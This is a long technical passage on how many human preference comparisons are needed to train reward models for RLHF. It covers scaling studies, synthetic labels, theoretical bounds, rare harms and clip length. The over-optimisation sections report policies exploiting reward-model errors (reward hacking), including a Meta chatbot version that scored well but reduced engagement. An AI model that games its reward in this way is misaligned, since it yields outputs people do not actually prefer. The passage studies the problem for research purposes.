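Stiennon and colleagues trained seven sizes of reward model, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on between 8,000 and 64,000 human comparisons. Each doubling of the data raised held-out accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and each doubling of the model's size raised it by about 1.8. Going from 8,000 comparisons to 64,000 is three doublings, which adds a little over three points. If the trend continued, gaining another three points would require about 512,000 comparisons in total. Making the model four times larger would add slightly more accuracy with no new comparisons.

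The trend can't continue forever, because people don't answer consistently enough for any model to predict them perfectly. The 6.7-billion-parameter reward model, trained on all the data, was already approaching the accuracy of a single human.

Bai and colleagues found a similar pattern in Anthropic's data. Accuracy rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, though some datasets were less regular. For *Llama 2*, Meta retrained reward models of several sizes as each weekly batch of comparisons came in. Accuracy was still rising when collection ended, with more than a million comparisons.

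Llama 2's final helpfulness reward model was surprisingly inaccurate on Meta's own helpfulness test pairs, choosing the preferred response in 63.2% of them. But it scored 72.0% on Anthropic's helpfulness pairs and 75.5% on OpenAI's summaries. The difference comes at least partly from how close in quality the two responses in a pair are. When Meta's annotators had called one response "significantly better", the model chose the same response 80.7% of the time. When they had called it "negligibly better" or said they were unsure, the figure was 54.7%, only slightly above the 50% expected by chance.

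Average accuracy therefore depends on how many close pairs the test contains, so it is a poor way to compare the data requirements of different projects. Bai and colleagues found that their reward models were less accurate when both responses were good. Good responses are harder to tell apart, and there were fewer of them to learn from. As a chat model improves, more of its comparisons are between two good responses, so accuracy can fall even as a project collects more data.

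### How few comparisons are too few

Most of these studies started with thousands of labels, so they show little about learning from fewer. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) tested smaller amounts in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using synthetic labels. They treated InstructGPT's reward model as the ground truth, used it to label 100,000 pairs, and trained smaller reward models on those labels. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did barely better than chance. Above that, all of them improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster.

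The results were limited by the number of different comparisons rather than the amount of training. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but going over the same comparisons four times instead of once made no difference.

2,000 comparisons is probably not a general minimum. Larger models needed about as many comparisons as smaller ones to get started, which, according to the paper, contradicts some of OpenAI's other internal results. More recent experiments by Aouad and colleagues suggest a lower threshold. Their curve starts at 600 labels and accounts for 99% of the variation in the best true reward across ten reward models. Given how they spaced the models, about three of the ten had 2,000 labels or fewer. The curve would not have fitted so well if those three had learned almost nothing.

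The reward models in that experiment started from Qwen3, a much newer model family than GPT-3. Better pretraining may have lowered the threshold, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

### Over-optimisation

A reward model's mistakes matter more once a policy trains against it. Training moves the policy towards responses with high scores, and some responses score highly only because the reward model overrates them. True quality rises with the score at first, but later levels off or falls while the score keeps rising, which researchers call over-optimisation.

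Gao and colleagues measured how it develops. They tracked how far the policy had moved from its starting point using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. For best-of-n sampling, the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. Choosing the best of 1,000 responses gives about 5.9. If d is the square root of the divergence, the true reward follows

R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling

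R(d) = d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning

The constant α describes how quickly true quality improves at first, and β describes how strongly the reward model's errors reduce it. Both constants differ between the two methods. For best-of-n, the formula gives a peak at d = α/(2β), where the true reward is α²/(4β). Halving β would double both the best achievable true reward and the distance the policy can move before quality starts to fall.

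More comparisons raised the true reward and reduced over-optimisation. But the amount of data affected α and β less regularly than the reward model's size did, so Gao and colleagues could not give a formula for its effect. They found weak evidence that two reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons withstand optimisation equally well, even if one reached that loss through more data and the other through a larger network.

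Aouad and colleagues later proposed a rule for how far to optimise with a given number of labels. M comparisons limit the gain to σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)), and they also prove a limit of σ√(2K), where K is the KL divergence. The two limits are equal when K = ln(1 + 2pM). Stopping well short of this point wastes some of the data, and going well beyond it risks exploiting the reward model's errors. Ten times as many comparisons raise this value of K by only about 2.3, which in best-of-n sampling is enough to choose from about ten times as many responses.

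A reward model trained on tens of thousands of comparisons can still be over-optimised. Stiennon and colleagues optimised summarisation policies to different degrees against a reward model trained on about 47,000 human labels, then asked people to judge the summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but heavy optimisation made them worse, and eventually the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with people's preferences.

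Bai and colleagues looked for over-optimisation without collecting new judgements. They split about 140,000 comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and trained policies against one while scoring them with the other. The two reward models gave similar scores until the policy had trained on about 150,000 of its own responses. After that, the reward model used for training gave noticeably higher scores than the other. Larger reward models were more robust.

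This test can only detect errors that the two halves don't share. For example, Anthropic's workers often preferred responses with web links that did not work. Both halves came from the same workers, so both reward models could have learned to give these responses higher scores, and the test would not have detected the error.

Over-optimisation also occurs in commercial products. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes fifteen versions of the model behind Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Reward models trained on annotators' comparisons guided each version. On conversations from the public, the reward model scored version 12 above its predecessor 70.7% of the time, a higher win rate than any successful version had. On conversations from internal testers, the win rate was only 43.7%. When Meta released version 12 to a random group of users, one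 measure of engagement barely changed and another fell by 2.9%. The team now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning. It collected new comparisons throughout the project, but these were evidently not enough to prevent over-optimisation.

### Whether more comparisons improve the policy

A more accurate reward model is useful only if it produces a better policy. *Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024) found that a larger and more varied set of preference data improved the reward model, but the policy improved less. Larger reward models helped the policy only modestly. Sampling more responses per prompt helped at first, but further increases brought only modest gains. The paper concluded that RLHF uses extra computing power less efficiently than pretraining does.

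Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) state this result more strongly in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, where they cite it as evidence that even a substantial increase in preference data brings "only insignificant performance gains". They attribute the small gains to the standard method of drawing all the comparisons from the original policy, and report that a method that updates the policy as answers arrive needs less than a tenth as many synthetic labels.

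Work by Aouad and colleagues suggests another explanation, that the gains are real but easy to miss. On their curve, going from 50,000 comparisons to 100,000 produces about a tenth of the total improvement between 600 and 300,000. A study that compared only those two sizes could easily find no clear difference, especially if it trained only one policy at each size.

The exact shape of the curve is less certain than the fact that it rises slowly. For the smallest reward models, the square root of the logarithm and the plain logarithm fitted almost equally well, with no statistically significant difference. For the largest, the square root fitted significantly better. Both fitted far better than a straight line, which accounted for only about half of the variation. On a plain logarithmic curve, every doubling of the data would bring the same gain, as Stiennon and colleagues found for accuracy,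 while with the square root each doubling would bring a little less than the one before.

So the two explanations are compatible: returns diminish for any fixed way of collecting data, but a better way can improve results at every number of comparisons. Neither explanation has been tested with human comparisons at this scale, since both studies used synthetic labels.

Adding prompts can even make a policy worse. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a method for selecting the prompts used to train the policy. Raising the share of newly collected prompts from 10% to 20% or 50% noticeably reduced performance, which the paper attributes to a shortage of good prompts. Because this result concerns prompts for the policy, it doesn't show that extra human comparisons for the reward model are harmful.

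### Human labels and machine labels

In language models, as in robotics, the largest recent experiments on data size rely on synthetic labels. Aouad and colleagues used 300,000 labels from a reward model with 70 billion parameters. Asghari and colleagues used up to 200,000 from a reward model based on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro.

These numbers leave out the human work of building the judges. The Gemini-based judge was trained on human feedback, and the judge in Gao and colleagues' experiments was trained on InstructGPT's 33,000 human rankings. The 2,000 or 20,000 labels needed in one of these studies are enough to imitate an existing judge, but building that judge took more.

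A synthetic judge may also be easier to imitate than a person. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the judge and the reward models that learned from it were all GPT-3 models, and the judge always gave the same answer to the same question. Asghari and colleagues tried to make their test more realistic by choosing a judge much larger than the model in training and drawing its answers at random, with probabilities from the Bradley–Terry model. These changes bring the labels closer to human ones, but they can't reproduce human habits that the judge never learned, such as rushing at the end of a shift.

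Commercial datasets increasingly combine both kinds of label. For the image-understanding part of Llama 3, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes three sources of preference pairs:

- Annotators compared responses from two models and rated them on a seven-point scale. Meta changed the pool of models every week.
- A program paired good responses with altered versions that contained errors, and marked the altered version as worse.
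- When Meta generated several responses and kept the best for training, the rejected ones became the losing side of new pairs.

With the last method, keeping one response out of sixteen gives fifteen pairs without any new human judgement. The number of pairs in such a dataset is therefore a poor guide to how many questions people answered.

### Small curated sets and large raw ones

A small set of good labels might work better than a large set of mixed quality. Meta found this for demonstrations, where people write the ideal response themselves. The Llama 2 team set aside millions of examples from outside sources, got better results from several thousand of its own, and stopped collecting at 27,540. For comparisons, however, accuracy was still rising after more than a million.

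Discarding doubtful comparisons has not helped. Stiennon and colleagues asked labellers how confident they were in each answer. Low-confidence answers improved the reward model less than high-confidence ones, but removing them made it worse. Excluding the labellers who agreed least with the researchers didn't help either. The weak labels apparently still contained enough information to outweigh their noise.

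Comparisons from other sources can also help. Meta used public datasets to start training its reward models, then kept them in the mixture because they did no measurable harm and might make the reward model harder to exploit. For the helpfulness model, half of the final training mixture came from Meta's safety comparisons and public datasets. For the safety model, a 10% share of helpfulness data was especially useful for pairs in which both responses were safe, since the choice then has to depend on something other than safety.

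Nie and colleagues curated their data to remove repetition and misleading clues, whereas Stiennon and colleagues removed answers they thought might be wrong. Meta's AI characters take part in millions of conversations, far more than annotators can read. The team removed nearly identical prompts, limited each character to 3% of the conversations, and reserved at least 10% for opening messages. It also filtered the pairs by differences in length and number of emojis, because a reward model can otherwise learn to favor responses that are longer or have more emojis. Seven of the eight versions released to the public increased engagement, but the training methods also changed between versions, so the results don't show how much of the improvement came from curation.

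## What sets the number of comparisons in theory

Statistical theory partly explains why the number of comparisons used ranges from 50 to 1.4 million. In the standard analysis, the number needed depends on how many features of behaviour affect the reward, how precisely the reward model must weight them, how evenly matched the two trajectories in each pair are, and whether the pairs show the behaviour that matters.

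Most of the proofs assume that the reward is a weighted sum of d features:

R = θ₁φ₁ + θ₂φ₂ + … + θ_dφ_d

A feature φ is a measurable property of a segment or response, such as a robot's average speed, and its weight θ is how much that property matters to the labeller. In the proofs, the features are known, so learning the reward means learning the weights, one for each of the d features. If z₁, z₂ and so on are the differences between A's features and B's, the reward gap is Δ = θ₁z₁ + θ₂z₂ + … + θ_dz_d.

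### A labeller who never makes a mistake

Suppose a reward has two features, speed and steadiness, with positive weights that add up to 1. The only unknown is the weight on speed, which lies between 0 and 1. The program shows the labeller two clips, one faster by one unit and the other steadier by one unit. If the labeller picks the faster clip, the weight on speed must be above 1/2. The next pair can set one unit of speed against three units of steadiness, which tests whether the weight is above 3/4. Every answer halves the remaining range, so ten answers narrow it to about a thousandth of its original width.

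Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*, extend this search to d features. It runs along d − 1 directions in turn, since the last weight follows from the others, and the number of questions grows as

d log(√d/ε)

where ε is the largest acceptable distance between the estimated weights and the true ones. If each question halves the range exactly, ten features and a distance of 0.01 take 72 questions. Making the estimate ten times as precise takes only 27 more.

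The search works only if a program can construct any pair it needs. With randomly drawn pairs, the number of error-free answers needed to correctly predict all but a fraction ε of new answers grows as d/ε. Halving the fraction of wrong predictions therefore takes twice as many answers, whereas the search needs only a few more.

### A labeller who follows the Bradley–Terry model

People answer less consistently when two items are close, and a single wrong answer would send the search into the wrong half of the range. Ge and colleagues therefore repeat each question and take the majority answer. If the better item wins with probability p, the number of repetitions grows as 1/(p − 1/2)². Near the end of the ten-feature search, the gap between the items is about 0.003 and p is 0.5008, so 1/(p − 1/2)² is about 1.4 million. Halving ε halves the distance between p and 1/2, which quadruples the repetitions.

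Fitting one reward model to all the answers is far more economical than repeating questions, but halving the error still takes four times as many labels. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

‖θ̂ − θ\*‖_(Σ+λI) ≤ C √[ (d + ln(1/δ)) / (γ²n) + λB² ], where γ = 1 / (2 + e^(−LB) + e^(LB))

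The symbols have these meanings:

- θ\* is the list of true weights, and θ̂ is the estimate that makes the observed answers most probable.
- d is the number of features, and n is the number of comparisons.
- δ is the acceptable chance that the guarantee fails.
- L is the greatest possible length of the feature list, treated as a vector, and B is the same for the weights. Every reward therefore lies between −LB and LB.
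- Σ is a matrix that records how much the features differ within the collected pairs. Apart from the small correction λ, the left-hand side is the typical error in the predicted reward gap over those pairs.
- λ is a small positive number, multiplied by the identity matrix I, that keeps the formula usable when some features never differ. It can be zero if the pairs cover every direction.
- C is a constant that doesn't depend on the other quantities.

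When λ is zero, the number of comparisons needed to guarantee an error of ε grows as d/(γ²ε²), where d is the number of features. Doubling the number of features roughly doubles the comparisons needed, and halving the error quadruples them.

The factor γ shrinks exponentially as the range of rewards widens. 1/γ² is about 91 when rewards lie between −2 and 2, and about 22,600 when they lie between −5 and 5, so the same guarantee requires about 250 times as many comparisons for the wider range.

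### How much one answer reveals

The exponential factor comes from pairs in which one item is far better than the other. Let p be the predicted probability that the labeller prefers A. The slope of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the gap is p − 1 if they choose A and p if they choose B. Squaring the slope and averaging over the two possible answers gives the Fisher information, which measures how precisely an answer locates the gap:

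p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

After n answers about the same gap, the standard error of the estimate is roughly 1/√[n p(1 − p)]. The last column of the table gives the number of answers needed to reduce it to 0.5.

| Reward gap | Chance that the better item wins | Information per answer | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 16 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 20 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 38 |
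| 3 | 95% | 0.045 | 89 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0066 | 602 |

An answer about a pair with a gap of 5 carries about 1/38 as much information about the gap's size as an answer about an evenly matched pair. The labeller picks the better item 99.3% of the time at a gap of 5 and 99.995% at a gap of 10, so it takes hundreds of answers to tell the two gaps apart.

Learning which item is better takes fewer answers when the gap between the two is larger. If people almost always prefer the same item, one answer is nearly enough. At a gap of 0.1, a majority vote needs about 1,100 answers to be right 95% of the time, although the wrong item is then only 0.1 worse.

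An evenly matched pair is informative only if its two items have different features. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) adds up the information from many answers by weighting each pair's feature differences by p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the person prefers the first item. Two identical clips are evenly matched, but their feature differences are all zero, so the answer gives no information about how much the person values each feature. A pair is more useful if one clip is much faster and the other is steadier by an equally valuable amount.

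In Zhu and colleagues' bound, γ is the value of p(1 − p) at a gap of LB, so the bound covers the case where every pair is that lopsided. If p is instead similar across pairs and n is large, the usual statistical approximation for the typical error in a predicted gap is √[d / (n p(1 − p))]. When pairs are nearly even, p(1 − p) is about 1/4, so reaching an error of ε takes about 4d/ε² comparisons.

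Inconsistent answers can also show how much better one clip is than another. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the share of answers that favour the better clip depends on the size of the gap, whereas a labeller who never errs picks the better clip every time, however small the gap. Ge and colleagues point out that this relationship can make weights learnable from pairs that would be useless with a perfect labeller.

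But inferring the gap this way depends on the labeller's attention. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) multiplies the gap by an attention factor before converting it into a probability. A 55% preference could then mean a gap of 0.2 with full attention or a gap of 2 with a tenth of it. When the scaled gap is small, the information in an answer falls with the square of the attention factor, so one answer given with full attention is about as informative as a hundred given with a tenth of it.

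### Bounds from 2025 and 2026

Recent papers have tried to remove the exponential factor, mostly by changing which items the labeller compares. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, give an example with three responses, whose rewards are 0, r − 2 and r. The starting policy nearly always produces the one with a reward of 0. If r is 10 and a method compares each new response with one from the starting policy, the best response wins 99.995% of the time and the second-best 99.97%. In a direct comparison, the best response would beat the second-best 88% of the time, a preference that is much easier to detect. Li and Yan prove that a method that keeps comparing against the starting policy can remain measurably worse than the best policy for up to e^r/2 rounds, or about 11,000 in this example.

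The remedy in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) is to replace the opponent as the policy improves. A new policy has to beat the current opponent by only a modest amount before it becomes the next opponent, so the comparisons stay informative. Chen, Chen and colleagues prove that the number of samples needed to come within ε of the best policy grows no faster than

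d R⁷ log(N/δ) / ε²

apart from smaller logarithmic factors, where R is the largest possible reward gap and N is the number of candidate reward functions. This was the first such bound in which R appears as a power instead of an exponent. The improvement matters mainly for extreme gaps: R⁷ is larger than e^R until R reaches about 21.5, where the worse response would win about once in two billion comparisons.

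*Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) studies comparisons of whole trajectories. Its bound, again without logarithmic factors, is κd³/ε², where κ is 1/[p(1 − p)] at the largest possible gap. An earlier method with similar assumptions had κ² instead of κ. When the largest possible gap is 5, κ² is about 22,600 and κ is about 150, but κ still grows exponentially with the gap.

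Other bounds concern the average shortfall, which is how far the policies tried during training fall below the best one on average. Li and Yan's own method updates both sides of the comparison, and its total shortfall over T rounds grows as T^((β+1)/(β+2)), where β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting policy. Halving the average shortfall multiplies the number of rounds by 2^(β+2), which is just over four at the values near 0.01 or 0.02 that Li and Yan cite for InstructGPT. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) improves an earlier √T bound on the total to log T, so halving the average takes a little over twice as many rounds.

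These guarantees all cover the hardest problem their assumptions allow, and many problems are easier. Zhao and Jun consider d pairs that share no features, so you can't learn about one pair from answers about the others. One pair has a gap of ε, and the rest have a gap of 1. A standard method that tries to measure every gap equally well needs about d/ε² answers to get every order right. A method that stops asking about a pair once its order is clear needs about d + 1/ε². With 1,000 pairs and an ε of 0.1, that is 1,100 answers instead of 100,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

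The table leaves out constants and most logarithmic factors, so it shows how the numbers grow and not how many comparisons to buy.

| Source | What ε measures | Growth in the number of answers or rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Ge and colleagues, labeller who never errs | Distance from the true weights | d log(√d/ε) |
| Zhu and colleagues | Typical error in predicted gaps | d/(γ²ε²) |
| Chen and colleagues | Shortfall of the final policy | dR⁷ log(N/δ)/ε² |
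| Schlaginhaufen and colleagues | Shortfall of the final policy | κd³/ε² |
| Li and Yan | Average shortfall during training | 1/ε^(β+2), times a polynomial in the other quantities |
| *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* | Average shortfall during training | 1/ε |
| Zhao and Jun, example above | The smallest gap | d + 1/ε² |

### Behaviour that no pair shows

More labels reduce the error only for features that differ within the pairs. Ge and colleagues prove this with an extreme case in which one item in every pair is better on every feature. A labeller who never errs will always choose that item, whatever weight they give each feature, so even a million answers would not show how much steadiness the labeller would give up for speed.

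Comparisons also have to link the items to each other. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) builds on a proof that the number of comparisons needed depends on both the margin between items and how well the comparisons link them. If annotators compare helpful answers only with other helpful answers, and refusals only with other refusals, their labels don't directly show when a refusal is better than an answer.

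Poor coverage is especially harmful when a policy is trained to maximize the learned scores. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four actions in which the policy that maximizes the fitted reward falls short of the best policy by at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons the same sampling method supplies. An action that the data barely covers can get a high score by chance, and the policy then selects it. Their solution, called pessimism, is to subtract from each score a margin that grows with the score's uncertainty. On the same problem, the pessimistic policy's shortfall shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons. They also see this as a justification for the usual penalty on moving away from the starting policy, since scores are least reliable for unfamiliar responses.

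Collecting comparisons during training doesn't guarantee coverage either. In another of Li and Yan's examples, an existing exploration method keeps comparing two poor responses with each other because it has uncertain estimates of how both compare with a third response, which is the best. There is at least a 16% chance that it never tries the third in the first e^(r/β)/2 rounds, where r is the range of rewards the method allows for. That is 11,000 rounds if r/β is 10 and over 240 million if it is 20.

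### Rare harms

Suppose a dangerous event appears in 1 segment in 1,000, and the program picks segments independently at random. The chance of missing it in N segments is 0.999^N. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, this has to fall to 0.05:

N = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 3,000 segments, or 1,500 pairs

If an event appears in one clip in a thousand, there is a 25% chance that none of the 700 comparisons used for the 2017 robot tasks would show it. For a 95% chance of seeing an event at least once, the number of clips needed is about 3 divided by the event's frequency. An event that appears in one clip in a million would therefore take 3 million clips, or 1.5 million pairs, which is more than all the comparisons collected for Llama 2. A real project could need more, because neighbouring clips from the same run often show the same thing.

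One sighting is also weak evidence, especially if the label might be wrong. It takes about 7,900 pairs to have a 95% chance of at least ten sightings. Nearly all of those sightings would be in pairs with an ordinary segment, because only one pair in a million would contain two dangerous segments, so the labels would show that the event is bad but very little about how bad it is.

The size of the penalty can decide what the agent does. If driving faster earns an extra 0.05 of reward per segment and causes a crash in 1 segment in 1,000, a crash penalty of 5 lowers the expected reward by 0.005 per segment, so the agent should drive faster. A penalty of 100 lowers it by 0.1, so the agent should slow down. Fifteen labellers who all reject the crash can't establish which penalty is right, because they would be unanimous about 90% of the time with a penalty of 5 and almost always with a penalty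 of 100.

The usual measures of quality can hide this problem. The event appears in about 0.2% of random pairs, so a reward model that got all of those pairs wrong would lose only 0.2 percentage points of held-out accuracy. Zhu and colleagues' bound has the same weakness, because it limits the typical error over the collected pairs. If a feature differs by one unit in 1 pair in 500, the bound allows an error in its weight about 22 times as large as for a feature that differs by one unit in every pair.

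A reward model meant to keep an agent away from rare harms therefore needs examples that someone has deliberately found or staged, including comparisons between harms of different severity. Anthropic's workers did some of this when they tried to provoke harmful responses. If the examples are left to online collection, the agent has to cause the harm first, which is acceptable in a simulator but not on a road. Pessimism can help without any examples because it discourages all unfamiliar behaviour, but that includes behaviour that is safe and useful.

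### Why language models need more than robots

The number of features accounts for some of the difference. A quadratic reward with 10 measurements has 65 coefficients, so 700 comparisons of nearly even pairs would give a typical error in the predicted gap of √(4 × 65/700), or about 0.6. Zhu and colleagues use the numbers in a large language model's last layer before the output as features, and there can be several thousand of them. With 4,000 features, the same precision would take about 43,000 comparisons, similar to the 33,000 rankings for InstructGPT and the 65,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries.

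The close match is partly luck, since real pairs are not all evenly matched and the projects did not aim for the same precision. GPT-2 learned to write cheerfully from 5,000 choices. By this calculation that is too few, since the typical error would be nearly 1.8 if each choice counted as one comparison. They were probably enough because, after pretraining, only a few of the thousands of features mattered for sentiment.

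Coverage adds to the difference. Every clip of a running robot shows its speed, so almost any pair helps to estimate the weight on speed. For a general assistant, a feature such as dosage accuracy differs only in the few pairs that mention a dosage, so the total number of comparisons has to be large to include enough of those pairs.

### Where the theory fails for deep networks

The linear theory assumes fixed features, but training a reward model usually changes the whole network. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that InstructGPT's training changed the whole network and that they fixed the features to simplify the analysis. Without fixed features, there is no obvious value for d. Setting d to the number of parameters in a 6-billion-parameter reward model would imply that it needs billions of comparisons, which is clearly wrong.

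It would also imply that larger reward models need more data, but in Stiennon and colleagues' experiments, larger models were more accurate with the same number of comparisons. A larger pretrained network may have better features, so fewer of them have to change. The theory can't predict this because it takes the features as given.

Simple inputs are not enough for the theory to apply. The Meta-World reward models received positions, but a weighted sum of raw positions can't express how the hand, the object and the goal relate to each other. Someone must first find features whose weighted sum can express those relationships.

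Aouad and colleagues assume almost the opposite about how learning carries over. In their simplified model, rewards are independent, so a comparison gives no information about any response outside the pair. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the policy can do no better on average than pick the best of those relevant to the prompt. The best of many draws from a bell curve improves only as the square root of the logarithm of the number of draws. The same upper limit holds whether the labeller is perfect or follows the Bradley–Terry model, because it comes from the variety of responses and not from errors in the labels.

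The slow curve from this world fitted Aouad and colleagues' experiments closely, even though real reward models do learn about responses they have never seen. The linear theory doesn't contradict that curve, because the theory describes error in the weights and the curve describes the reward of the best response found. But someone who planned a language-model project using only the linear theory could expect four times the data to halve the remaining shortfall, when on the measured curve the shortfall would shrink by much less.

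## How segment length changes the number needed

Longer clips give annotators more context for judging what the agent did. But each comparison still yields only one choice between two clips, so the reward model has to attribute that choice across more time steps, and the annotator spends longer watching. The best clip length depends largely on whether a project is limited by the number of comparisons or by the time annotators can spend watching.

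### What one answer can teach about a long clip

A clip's total score is the sum of its steps' scores, so each answer changes all of those scores in the same direction by the same amount. Suppose a robot stumbles at step 12 of a 25-step clip, and the annotator prefers the other clip. Training lowers the scores of all 25 steps, including the 24 in which the robot walked normally. Only other comparisons that show similar walking without the stumble can correct this.

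Even so, long clips are useful when answers are scarce, because it takes fewer comparisons to catch a rare mistake. Suppose a stumble lasts one step and happens at random about once in 1,000 steps. A 95% chance of seeing one takes about 1,500 pairs of single-step clips but only 60 pairs of 25-step clips. Finding the step with the stumble takes about five more error-free answers, if a program can keep cutting the clip in half and asking which half is worse. The advantage disappears if you count the steps watched, because both sets of pairs contain 3,000 steps.

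### Why the 2017 clips lasted a second and a half

Christiano and colleagues found the same pattern in practice. Longer clips were significantly more helpful per clip but significantly less helpful per frame. On the robot tasks, they also tried replacing clips with single time steps, and concluded that they would have needed significantly more comparisons to get the same results. They couldn't run this test on Atari, where the reward model takes several consecutive frames as input.

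Very short clips save little time, because people need a while to understand what they are seeing. If every answer takes at least three seconds, an annotator can give at most 1,200 an hour. A single frame also leaves out important information, such as how fast Cheetah is running. Above a certain length, the time per answer grew roughly in proportion to clip length, and Christiano and colleagues tried to choose the shortest clip for which this was true. These clips lasted 1.5 seconds on the robot tasks (15 to 60 time steps, depending on the task) and 1.7 seconds on Atari (25 steps).

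Whole trajectories are the longest segments people can compare. The human time spent in earlier work implies that comparing two of them took more than ten times as long as comparing two of the 2017 clips.

A segment length that suits one game may be too short for another. The paper suggests that human answers failed on Q\*bert because the clips were confusing. The player has to change the colour of every cube in a pyramid, and a 1.7-second clip shows only a few hops. Answers from a program that adds up points, which doesn't require interpreting the hops, worked much better. That fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the human answers also contained mistakes and disagreements between contractors.

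### Judging where a clip leads

Short clips also cut off the consequences of what they show. The Bradley–Terry model, as researchers usually apply it, assumes that people judge a clip by the reward collected within it. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people instead judge how far the clip departs from good decisions. They call this departure regret. For a task without chance events, it is

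regret = V(start) − [R(clip) + V(end)]

Here R(clip) is the total reward within the clip, and V is the most reward the agent could still collect from a given situation. If every action in the clip was the best available, the regret is zero. The predicted chance of preferring A to B is the logistic function of B's regret minus A's.

Knox and colleagues illustrate the difference with two clips of a car near a brick wall. Clip A shows the car speeding towards the wall and ends just before an unavoidable crash. In clip B, the car is about to crash at the start but escapes with a scrape. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a scrape and 10 for a crash.

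| | Clip A, heading for the wall | Clip B, escaping with a scrape |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible reward from the start | 0 | −1 |
| Reward within the clip | 0 | −1 |
| Best possible reward from the end | −10 | 0 |
| Regret | 10 | 0 |

People choose A 73% of the time if they judge by summed reward, but they choose B 99.995% of the time if they judge by regret. If a reward model assumes that people judge by summed reward, training it on choices based on regret will wrongly raise its score for scraping the wall.

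If clip A continued until the crash, its total would be −10 and the two accounts would give the same prediction. In a task without chance events, this is true of any trajectories that start in the same place and run to the end. The value of a shorter clip depends more on what happens after it ends.

To test which account describes people better, Knox and colleagues had Amazon Mechanical Turk workers compare clips from a game in which a van crosses a 10-by-10 grid, gaining 50 for reaching its destination and losing 50 for hitting a sheep. After learning the rules and practising, 50 of the workers gave 1,812 usable answers. Predicting these answers from regret gave an average cross-entropy loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing. Regret predicted the answers better than summed reward did, but neither predicted them well.

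Using the regret account also reduced the number of answers needed. The researchers divided the 1,812 answers into groups and trained a reward model on each. With about 180 answers or more, both accounts always led to a nearly optimal policy. With about 18 to 90, the regret account did so more often than the summed-reward account. The researchers had collected some of the pairs specifically to improve the summed-reward account, and without those pairs it did worse than a policy that moved at random.

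This advantage may be hard to reproduce outside a small grid. The method has to estimate the best possible future from every situation. It also relies on annotators to recognise good decisions, which a beginner watching an expert game of Go often can't do.

#### Behaviour that is longer than the clip

Knox and colleagues prove that, for any fixed clip length, there is a task in which no number of error-free answers based on summed reward is enough to identify the best policy. Suppose a robot can reach its goal by a one-step shortcut with a penalty of 10 or by a three-step detour. The detour is better if each of its steps has a penalty of 3, for a total of 9, but worse if each has a penalty of 4, for a total of 12.

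Two-step clips can't distinguish these cases. Two steps of the detour carry a total penalty of 6 or 8, both less than 10, so an annotator who adds up rewards prefers the detour clip either way. Three-step clips would distinguish them here, but would fail too if the detour were longer. Inconsistent answers can help because they reveal the size of the reward gap. Annotators who look ahead can also help, since they would consider the rest of the detour.

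Comparing clips of equal length also can't reveal a constant added to the reward at every step, because it changes both totals by the same amount. This is harmless when every run has the same length. But suppose the agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal. If the reward model instead learns a gain of 1 point per step, the agent does best by never reaching the goal. Knox and colleagues suggest that this may be partly why researchers often make all runs the same length.

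### Yes-or-no answers about long stretches

In *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) work out how much faster an agent can learn when an annotator judges its behaviour in smaller pieces. Each run has H steps, divided into m equal segments. The annotator gives each segment a thumbs up or a thumbs down, and the chance of a thumbs up is the logistic function of the segment's total reward. They measure the total shortfall from the best policy during training. This is also usually called regret, but it is a different quantity from the regret in Knox and colleagues' model.

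Du and colleagues prove an upper bound on the shortfall that contains the factor

exp(H r_max / 2m)

where r_max is the largest possible reward for one step. They also prove that no algorithm can avoid an exponential factor of nearly this size in the hardest cases. If H r_max is 10, the factor is about 148 for a single segment and 2.7 for five.

As with lopsided pairs, this happens because answers about extreme totals hardly vary. Over 20 steps, a policy that earns 0.5 per step gets a thumbs up 99.995% of the time, and one that earns 0.45 gets it 99.988% of the time. Over four steps, the percentages are 88% and 86%.

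Du and colleagues also study annotators who report each segment's total reward as a number, with some random error. The number of segments then makes almost no difference, because having more observations is offset by each one covering less behaviour. Dividing an answer among many steps therefore does not cause this problem by itself.

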